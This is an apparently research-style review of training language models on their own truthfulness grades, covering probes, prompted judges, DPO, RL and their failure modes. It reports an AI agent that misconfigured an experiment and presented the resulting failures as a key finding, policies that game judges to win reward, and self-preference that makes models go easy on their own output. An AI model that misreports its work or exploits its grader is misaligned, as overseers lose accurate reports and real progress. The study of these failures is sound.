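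To test this, the researchers used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for CCS and for two simpler methods of grouping activations. The simpler methods and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts mostly by the added word, and some of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

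Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers admit that this does not prove the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because the probes may only have registered whether the prompt used the same word twice ("positive" or "negative") or each word once.

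A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion. The prompt's examples showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer. The simpler methods still scored well.

More broadly, the paper argues that better consistency rules may not fix this. To predict internet text, a model must represent what political groups, cultures and believers in various superstitions think, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. An earlier suggestion was to list the few features that behave like truth and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few.

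They also tested the probes on TruthfulQA. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor under a plain prompt but improved when the prompt included the benchmark's instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic in the other models they tested. They regard the wording as irrelevant to the model's knowledge, so they count the change as a failure. The change is also consistent with the view that models have learned the correct answers but need a prompt that elicits them. Under either interpretation, a developer would need gold labels to find out which wording worked best.

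### Asking for truth by name

A prompted judge has an advantage over a probe because the developer can name the concept they want in the prompt. Wen and colleagues tested a prompt that left the concept out. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge only to decide which poem was better. ICM, their method for finding labels that predict one another, did no better than random guessing.

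The task was designed to be impossible, since nothing in the question points to the sun. Truthfulness is an easier concept to elicit because models are trained on many discussions of it. But people also call a statement true when it is widely accepted, when an authority supports it or when they agree with it politically. The word "true" alone may not separate these meanings.

Using pretrained Llama 3.1 models, Canavan and colleagues tested several unsupervised methods, including zero-shot prompts, bootstrapped prompts and CCS. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which were trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to harder questions.

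In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K math problem, and had to judge whether it was true that the first was more correct. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given a particular answer. They took this answer from one of the two solutions at random, so the professor was right half the time.

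The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. The authors hypothesize that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar, so unsupervised methods are more likely to detect it instead of truth.

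Some deference to a professor is reasonable. The judge had no evidence that this one was guessing, and it had to give a verdict without working through the problem. A judge that could do the math first might rely less on the professor. But on questions it can't work out, a judge may have little to rely on except what people say, so the experiment is a good reason to be cautious about its verdicts on those questions.

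The next test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the labels each method produced matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, they still matched political leaning better, except for some methods that combined many probes.

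Lack of knowledge may explain part of this result. A small model may not have learned the budget figure a politician misquoted, while the statement's wording often reveals its political slant. Whatever the cause, a training reward meant for truthful answers would favour answers with a particular slant.

Features other than politics can also replace the one in the prompt. The researchers asked whether each comment from a news site was sexually explicit. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

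### Confidence where there is no true answer

Some questions have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good judge would give intermediate scores to opposing answers to such questions and reserve extreme scores for claims it can assess. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model by mixing GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative statements about values.

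They measured relative confidence as the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the math scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores)

The formula assumes equal numbers of math and political items. If the two sets of scores have the same mean, the result is 50% when their variances are equal and about 91% when the math scores have ten times the variance. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

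The measure also falls when math and politics have different average scores, even if the political scores are tightly grouped. This happened with CCS, which mostly separated the two datasets, so overconfidence does not fully explain its low result. Bootstrapped prompting was a clearer case of overconfidence because it graded the math well but was also confident about political values.

Training on such grades would reward the policy for treating one side of a value question as fact. Discarding answers with a P(True) near 0.5 would not prevent this, because the scores for these answers are not near 0.5.

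The mix of right and wrong answers can also affect the result. CCS probes did significantly worse when all the GSM8K solutions used to train them were correct than when the set was balanced. A good policy may produce mostly correct answers, and a developer without an answer key can't check the balance.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding the labelled easy examples to CCS. Both sometimes helped, but neither did so consistently. They did not test fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used for their strongest results, so a fine-tuned judge might do better on these tests.

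### Preference for the model's own answers

In self-grading, a model judges text written by a copy of itself, and even the strongest models produce work with flaws that a judge would need to catch. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

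A model can miss such a flaw in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. These tasks involve quality and judgement as well as truth, but a judge that overlooks such a mistake would give a false conclusion a high grade.

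Models also tend to favour their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Even models whose answers the panel ranked among the worst did this, so the bias is not just the result of strong models correctly recognising that their answers are better.

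The size of the bias varies, and on other tests some models underrate themselves. *UDA* (2025) compared how judges and their peers rated the same answers to difficult user requests, and found differences from −38% to +90%. The paper suggests that models may favour familiar writing styles, to which they assign high probabilities.

If a judge added the same bonus to every answer from its own model, the order of those answers would not change, so preference pairs made from them would be unaffected. But more wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold. With a bonus of 0.1, an answer that deserved a score of 0.45 would pass a threshold of 0.5. If the bonus is larger for more familiar answers, it changes the order too, and training would reinforce whatever the policy already tends to say, which for the goldfish question is the myth.

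The layout of the prompt can reduce some of this bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated an action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own earlier output than when a user presented it. *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, a post about the work, reports that in one test on code, the AUROC was 0.99 for other models' code but 0.89 when a model judged code it had just written. Copying the answer into a new prompt, as the standard P(True) method does, avoids presenting it as the judge's own earlier output. Using a different model as the judge would also avoid direct self-preference, though that model might share the policy's misconceptions.

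### Why these failures go unnoticed

A developer with an answer key would quickly notice if a judge graded by political leaning. Without an answer key, the usual signs of success can all be misleading. The average P(True) rises whether training teaches the model facts or myths. Consistent labels may reflect a consistent false belief, and high confidence appears even on questions with no true answer. People who check a sample by hand will approve errors that they also believe.

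Self-preference is hard to measure for a similar reason. If a judge scores its own answers above another model's, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting trusted "gold" judgements from the judge's scores, which again requires someone who can assess the answers.

Unsupervised methods are most useful where no labels exist, such as in catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Without labels, nobody can measure the methods' accuracy, so they can fail unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures. Good results on GSM8K do not rule them out, because the real task may contain a salient feature that the benchmark lacks.

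A developer can still run some checks without an answer key. One, based on the experiments with Alice and the professor, is to add a randomly chosen opinion to the prompt and count how often the verdict changes to match it. A random opinion carries no information about the right answer, so a judge that follows it is using something other than the facts. The same check works for punctuation, length or a stated political affiliation. It misses any feature that the developer hasn't thought to vary and any misconception that the judge holds regardless of what the prompt adds.

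## Turning grades into training

Once the judge has graded several answers to each question, the developer uses the grades to change the policy's weights. In this step, the third of Greenblatt's, the grades can serve as a filter, a ranking or a reward. In the formulas below, x is a question, y is an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y, and π₀(y | x) is that probability before training.

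### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The simplest method throws away the answers with low grades and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. The developer keeps every answer above a threshold, or only the best answer to each question, and adjusts the weights to

maximise Σ log π(y | x), summed over the kept answers

Training uses the same objective as pretraining, but the text is the model's own accepted answers. The judge finishes grading before training starts, so it is frozen. A developer who repeats the cycle can keep the original judge or use the newly trained model as the judge.

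Suppose half of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. It accepts 40 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are correct. A policy that learned to imitate them perfectly could go from 50% to 67% accuracy. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so a stricter judge that accepted 40% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones would also reach 67%, but with half as many answers to train on.

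The policy may gain much less than this. If it always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, the accepted answers are still 67% correct, but they are the answers it would have given anyway. The filter can only help with questions the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Repeating the process may not help either. A second round would reach 80% if the judge again accepted 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, but a frozen judge grades the same answer the same way every time, so the 20 wrong answers that passed the first time would pass again.

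### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question, so it always compares answers that the policy could have given in the same situation. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used it in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, partly because standard reinforcement learning algorithms are complex to implement and tune. The developer marks the answer with the higher grade as preferred (y₊) and the other as rejected (y₋), and minimises

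loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Each ratio shows how much more probable training has made an answer. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. With β = 1 the same change lowers it to 0.22, which leaves less to gain from moving further. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

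DPO uses only the order of the two grades, so the judge's overconfidence does no harm, but a pair graded 0.52 and 0.51 counts as much as a pair graded 0.95 and 0.05. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses a variant that uses the size of the gap. It trains the policy to make the difference between the two β log terms match the difference between the two grades. In both versions the judge is frozen, unless the developer samples and grades new answers for another round.

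### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training and the judge grades them as they come. The usual objective is to

maximise the average of P(True | x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without it, a policy can get high rewards by exploiting quirks of the judge. Huang and colleagues give the exact form of the best policy under this objective:

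π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(P(True | x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that dividing by the total over all answers gives the probabilities. On the goldfish question, the policy started with 70% on "a few seconds" and 30% on "months". If the judge grades these answers 0.1 and 0.9, the best policy gives "months" 68% of the time with β = 0.5, and 99.9% with β = 0.1. If the judge instead favors the myth, grading "a few seconds" 0.8 and "months" 0.3, then "months" falls to 14% with β = 0.5. With either judge, an answer that starts at zero probability stays there.

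A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A question whose answers all get the same grade therefore has no effect on training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a variant of GRPO in a setup close to Greenblatt's. Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, wrote six solutions to each GSM8K math problem. The researchers then asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as with rewards from the answer key, but it collapsed when they trained for much longer. Such a fast rise without outside information suggests that the model could already solve most of the problems.

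The judge in reinforcement learning can be a frozen copy of the policy or a live one that changes with it. *What Is Missing* (2026), which has a model criticise its own answers, hypothesises that a live judge may make training less stable because the feedback keeps changing. Rentschler and Roberts used a live judge in their main experiment and found little difference when they froze it. A developer can also train a separate judge first, as Wen and colleagues did with their ICM reward model.

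### Why a model can improve without new facts

These methods can't give the model new information about the world, because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Huang and colleagues argue that self-training can still help, because a model may be able to recognise a good answer that it would rarely produce. A model can easily compute the probability of a response it is given, but finding the most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. Training on the model's own grades makes the answers it already rates highly more likely, so that it gives them directly instead of having to generate and compare many. Huang and colleagues call this "sharpening".

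Sharpening by fine-tuning provably works if the starting model gives good answers often enough for them to turn up among the samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can work even when good answers are rarer. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the best of 50 answers often beat building one answer from the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on their best answers also improved them significantly.

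However, the proofs grade an answer by the probability of the whole answer, not by P(True). That would be a poor way to grade misconceptions, since Ren and colleagues found that it did worse than guessing at judging PaLM-2's answers to TruthfulQA.

Avoiding new facts in training may even be an advantage. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* by training Llama-2-7B to write biographies. The model got 39% of its facts right on its own, and 55% with retrieved passages in its prompt. But when the researchers used DPO to train it toward the assisted biographies and away from its own, its unaided accuracy fell to 24%, and errors per biography rose from 22 to 35. When they trained it toward its more accurate unaided biographies and away from its less accurate ones, accuracy rose to 42%. According to *FLAME*, accuracy probably fell in the first case because the assisted biographies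 contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on them encouraged it to make claims beyond its knowledge.

### Training on confidence or on Wikipedia

Tian and colleagues trained two versions of a policy, one using the model's own confidence and one using a reference text. For both, GPT-3.5 first split each answer into individual claims.

In the Wikipedia version, a Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking checked whether the relevant article supported each claim, and the grade was the share of supported claims. In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. A claim's confidence was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the grade was the average confidence over all claims. Both versions then used DPO on every pair of answers to the same prompt. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so there were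 about 13,300 pairs for the 296 people in the training set.

The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer, with the share correct in brackets. The baseline is the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled answers. All the test questions were about people or medical conditions that did not appear in training.

| Model and task | Baseline | Own confidence | Wikipedia |
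|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 (57%) | 10.6 / 2.9 (78%) | 14.8 / 3.8 (81%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 (63%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (71%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 (70%) | 11.3 / 2.1 (85%) | 17.1 / 2.0 (90%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 (64%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78%) |

Training on the model's own confidence achieved most of the gain from Wikipedia grading on biographies, but much less of it on medical questions. With confidence training, Llama-1's biographies lost about nine wrong facts each but also about three correct ones, whereas Wikipedia grading increased the number of correct facts in all four cases. Wikipedia grading had an advantage in this comparison because the same kind of check produced both its training grades and its test scores. Human raters confirmed that it helped, rating Llama-1's biographies 85% correct,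 up from 58%, but they did not rate the confidence version.

The confidence grade is also flawed because it does not depend on whether the model's most common answer matches the claim in the text. If a biography gives 1951 as the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth and all 20 sampled answers are 1955, the claim still gets the highest grade. The grade measures how consistently the model answers the question. The confidence scores used to train Llama-2 also came from Llama-1, so only the Llama-1 results are strictly self-grading.

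In a separate comparison, replacing GPT-3.5's claims and questions with names and other entities picked out by a simple program lowered accuracy on biographies from 84% to 69%.

As Greenblatt expected, the self-graded models changed their style. They wrote simpler, more direct sentences, and GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained Llama-1 as less conversational in 78% of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also improved, so the training changed more than their style.

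### Training on few-shot grades

Zhang and colleagues, who graded biographies claim by claim, came closer to Greenblatt's proposal by training Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B on P(True) itself.

1. The model wrote 30 answers to each question.
2. The same model graded them with a few-shot true/false prompt.
3. The researchers ranked the answers and preferred the top 30% for Llama-7B or the top half for Llama-2-7B. Pairing every preferred answer with every rejected one gave Llama-2-7B up to 15 × 15 = 225 pairs per question.
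4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

They then repeated the process with a judge that they had fine-tuned on graded answers, a step they call Self-Knowledge Tuning, or SK-Tuning. The model answered 82,362 questions 30 times each, and a separate language model compared each answer with the answer key. This produced about 2.5 million graded examples, on which they minimised

loss = −log σ( log p(right letter) − log p(wrong letter) )

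For a correct answer, the right letter is A, and σ(log p(A) − log p(B)) equals p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), which is P(True). SK-Tuning therefore raises P(True) for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. It improved the Llama-2 judge's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67 on MMLU and from 0.51 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

The next table shows how the policies changed. The first two measures are percentages of TruthfulQA answers, and the third is the percentage of correct facts in biographies.

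| Model | Measure | Before | Few-shot judge | Tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Truthful | 30.4 | 42.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama-7B | Truthful and informative | 26.9 | 41.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-7B | Correct facts | 30.7 | 31.3 | 38.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Truthful | 50.4 | 44.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Truthful and informative | 39.0 | 41.1 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Correct facts | 40.5 | 42.7 | 46.5 |

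The paper summarises the tuned judge's advantage as 12 points on truthful and informative answers and 4 points on biographies. Those figures are right for Llama-2-7B, but for Llama-7B they are about 4 and 7 points. The tuned judge produced the better policy in every comparison, though two models are too few to estimate how much it usually helps.

Training on the few-shot judge's grades lowered Llama-2-7B's share of truthful answers by six points and raised its share of informative ones from 88% to 95%, so the model had mostly learned to say more. This is unsurprising, since the judge's AUROC on TruthfulQA was close to chance. Llama-7B improved a lot, but some of that gain may come from differences in testing, because Zhang and colleagues took its starting scores from earlier papers. On biographies, training on the judge's grades raised scores by only one or two points. Zhang and colleagues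 also reran Tian and colleagues' confidence method and got almost the same results as with the few-shot judge, at 30.9% and 42.7%. Their training set had only 50 people, which may explain why the method worked less well than in the original paper.

The best policy still had trouble with misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 of its wrong TruthfulQA answers and found that superstitions were among the five most difficult kinds of error. For example, the policy claimed that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck.

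Zhang and colleagues present the method as needing no external knowledge or human intervention, but SK-Tuning depended on answer keys, GPT-3.5 split the biographies into claims and wrote the questions, and GPT-4 wrote the sample biographies. The few-shot results on TruthfulQA are the fairest test of Greenblatt's idea, and they are much weaker than the headline results.

### Doing without a stronger model

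Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) removed most of this help in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. The model writes 30 answers to a question, and a simple program splits them into sentences. A small language model groups sentences with similar meanings. Each answer gets +1 for every sentence whose group has at least two members and −1 for every sentence that stands alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

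They trained the models on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and tested them on both LongFact and biographies. Llama-3-8B's share of correct facts rose from 79.8% to 82.1% on LongFact and from 55.9% to 58.0% on biographies. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, improved more, from 78.0% to 84.6% and from 41.7% to 51.8%. In three of these four cases, the method beat an alternative that checked facts against Wikipedia. However, because the method measures agreement, it would also reward a false claim that is repeated consistently.

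### Why rewarding truth pays for silence

A policy rewarded only for truthfulness should learn to say "I don't know" unless it is certain, because "I don't know" should earn close to 1, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 on average.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns s, and a wrong answer costs c. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering pays when p − c(1 − p) > s, which means

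p > (s + c) / (1 + c)

| Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | Answering pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% (never) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% (always) |

*TruthRL* (2025) explains the problem with the last row. If a model samples one refusal and one false answer, both earn −1, so GRPO does not favor the refusal. Giving refusals 0 instead fixes this by scoring them above false answers.

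These thresholds assume that the judge is always right. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used the rewards in the second row with prompted judges. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer everything. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 25%. The researchers raised the cutoff until the judges accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. But a developer who wants the cutoff to match the true share of correct answers needs an answer key.

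A model can also reduce its risk of error in a long answer by making fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true and the reward is 1 only when every claim is true, an answer with one claim gets 0.9 on average and an answer with ten gets 0.35. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward like this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, with a small penalty for answers that contained little information. In one version, the share of Qwen3-4B's biographical claims that were correct rose from 29% to 52%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography questions. Another model, trained on trivia questions, first became more cautious. Its rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy rose significantly only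 later.

In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team measured what such answers leave out. For each question, two large models wrote a checklist of points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
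|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |

The combined reward gives 50% of the weight to support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to whether the answer is better than one from the starting model. It improved both support and coverage, but produced less than half the gain in support that came from rewarding support alone. It worked better on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Rewarding support alone raised that model's share of fully supported answers from 21% to 51% but cut its checklist score from 0.36 to 0.16. The combined reward raised the share to 38% and the checklist score to 0.46.

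Rewarding detail without a checklist encourages a model to pad its answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained for factuality alone won only 43.5% of comparisons with the starting model, partly because some of its facts were less relevant. Another reward led the model to add true but general statements. These inflated its scores for precision and detail, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. Combining the factuality reward with one for relevance brought the win rate to 54.4% and raised precision by 23.1 points.

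Chen and colleagues' scoring partly counters the incentive to say less, because it adds up points instead of averaging them. The model can therefore raise its score by adding claims that other samples support, not only by dropping doubtful ones. Llama-3's answers to LongFact grew from 121 claims to 144, but Phi-3's shrank from 90 to 71, probably because more of its sentences had no match in other samples, which made short answers safer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewards based on fact-checking push models towards a "less-is-better" strategy, so it also tries to get a model to express all its knowledge without going beyond it.

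*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a strict reward, giving Qwen3 models a 1 only if a check against retrieved documents found the whole output correct. This cut hallucination in open-ended writing by 39.3% without making the models worse at math, coding or following instructions, while a graded reward did reduce quality. However, those tests might not detect a loss of detail or creative ability. In *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarding Qwen3-4B only for supported claims lowered its win rate in creative writing from 21% to 11%.

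### Transfer to other questions

Greenblatt also wondered whether any improvement would extend to questions unrelated to the training set. Experiments with other factuality grades have had conflicting results. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of biographies with several preference methods. Nearly all the methods improved the model's biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other material, including questions with false premises. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) had more success by removing facts from the training texts before fine-tuning. Models trained on biographies, plots or medical text became more factual in the other domains too, though training on the target domain worked better when possible. Most of these models also gave less detail and declined to answer more often.

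Models can also learn a general habit of checking their own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to draft an answer, ask itself a related question, compare the two answers and then decide whether to reply. This reduced hallucination by 9.7–53.3% while lowering recall by only 0.4–5.7%. Training on just one dataset also helped on others. The training has to leave out false drafts so that the model doesn't learn them, which requires a way to identify them.

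Rentschler and Roberts found that the effect of a self-graded reward can also carry over to a different test, though their reward was not for truth. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on reading-comprehension questions with a reward from the answer key, either alone or with a second reward for answers that the model judged its source text to support. On a separate test in which the source text contradicts the facts, the model followed the text, and so gave a false answer, 70% of the time with both rewards and 62% of the time with the answer key alone.

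Some of the transfer in these studies may be caution. A model that has learned to leave out doubtful claims can do so on any subject without necessarily getting better at telling myths from facts. Greenblatt's proposed comparison would help separate caution from this ability, especially with informativeness scored alongside truthfulness, but none of these studies compared training on TruthfulQA's own questions with training on unrelated ones.

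## How training on the model's own grades goes wrong

A judge can grade most answers correctly and still be a bad source of reward, because training changes the mix of answers it grades. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers, all wrong answers of one particular kind, and 10% of other wrong answers. If 60% of the policy's answers are correct and 2% are of that kind, the judge grades about 82% of them correctly. But if each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0, a policy that gives only correct answers averages 0.8, while one that gives only wrong answers of that kind averages 1.

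The table uses the earlier formula for the best policy, π* ∝ π₀ · e^(reward/β), with each kind's acceptance rate as its reward. A smaller β lets training move the policy further from the starting model.

| β | Correct answers | Favoured wrong answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 4% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 8% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
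| 0.05 | 35% | 65% | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises while training removes the ordinary mistakes, then falls almost to zero as the favoured mistake takes over. The reward rises throughout.

A policy can exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes produces answers that trigger the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore multiplies how often the policy produces a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of answers are of that kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 answers rewards about three of them. The researchers planted 14 kinds of worthless answer in a small Qwen model's fine-tuning data, then trained the model on math problems. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it started with the kind that had the highest product. That was also the kind the judge accepted most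 often in only 6 of those runs.

In these experiments, policies trained on hard problems exploited one judge in all three runs, although it was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers. They exploited a less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one of three runs. Both judges could see the correct answer. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. However, the policy almost never produced such answers until Lyu and colleagues planted them, and no exploitation occurred in the control runs without planted answers.

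### More convincing but no more correct

The wrong answers that a judge accepts can look quite normal. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own grades for GSM8K math problems. The main experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters and repeated this cycle twice:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model graded the answers without an answer key.
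3. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

The model had to answer in a fixed format without thinking first, which kept its accuracy low. On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers that passed were cleanly presented solutions with arithmetic errors. In a control experiment, Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key. Accuracy then rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the self-grades, not DPO, caused the inflation.

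The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

If the model's accuracy is 0.20 and the judge accepts 91% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of right ones, the share of answers accepted exceeds the share that are right by 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.72. This gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09.

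Zhou also tried TruthfulQA, where 89% of the model's answers were truthful at the start, and found no exploitation. The pass rate stayed slightly below the accuracy. This test is the closest to Greenblatt's proposal, and the result is encouraging, but accuracy started so high that the pass rate had little room to exceed it.

On GSM8K, the wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in training:

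| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Over three runs, an average of 65% of wrong answers passed the judges from all three model families after training. The Llama judge alone accepted 57% in the run shown, so adding the other two judges hardly helped.

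This effect can occur without training. When a judge chose the best of 16 programs for each coding problem, the gap between its verdicts and the results of hidden tests was 0.59, compared with 0.20 for a single program. Whether training leads to exploitation also depends partly on chance. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, exploitation appeared in three of five runs.

### Making the judge answer first

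Zhou attributes these failures to anchoring. A judge that sees a proposed answer tends to assess how plausible it looks instead of working out the solution. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two reduced this to 1.2%.

In the strictest version, the judge never sees the policy's answer:

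1. The judge receives only the question and solves it.
2. A program compares the judge's final answer with the policy's.
3. The policy's answer passes only if the two match.

A wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers accepted cannot exceed the judge's own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it acted as the judge, so the limit was 7%. It accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, while still accepting 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used this method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

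The remedy prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. It also requires a judge that can solve the problems. On coding problems, making the judge answer first narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The judge must write a full solution for every grade, and the final answers have to be short enough for a program to compare. To grade a biography, the judge would have to commit to something else first, such as a checklist.

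The judge in the main experiment also had an unusual advantage over the policy. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which had to answer without thinking, solved about 20%. If the policy and the judge had the same abilities, this reward would mostly measure whether two attempts by one model agree, so it would do little to correct false beliefs that the model held before training.

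### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

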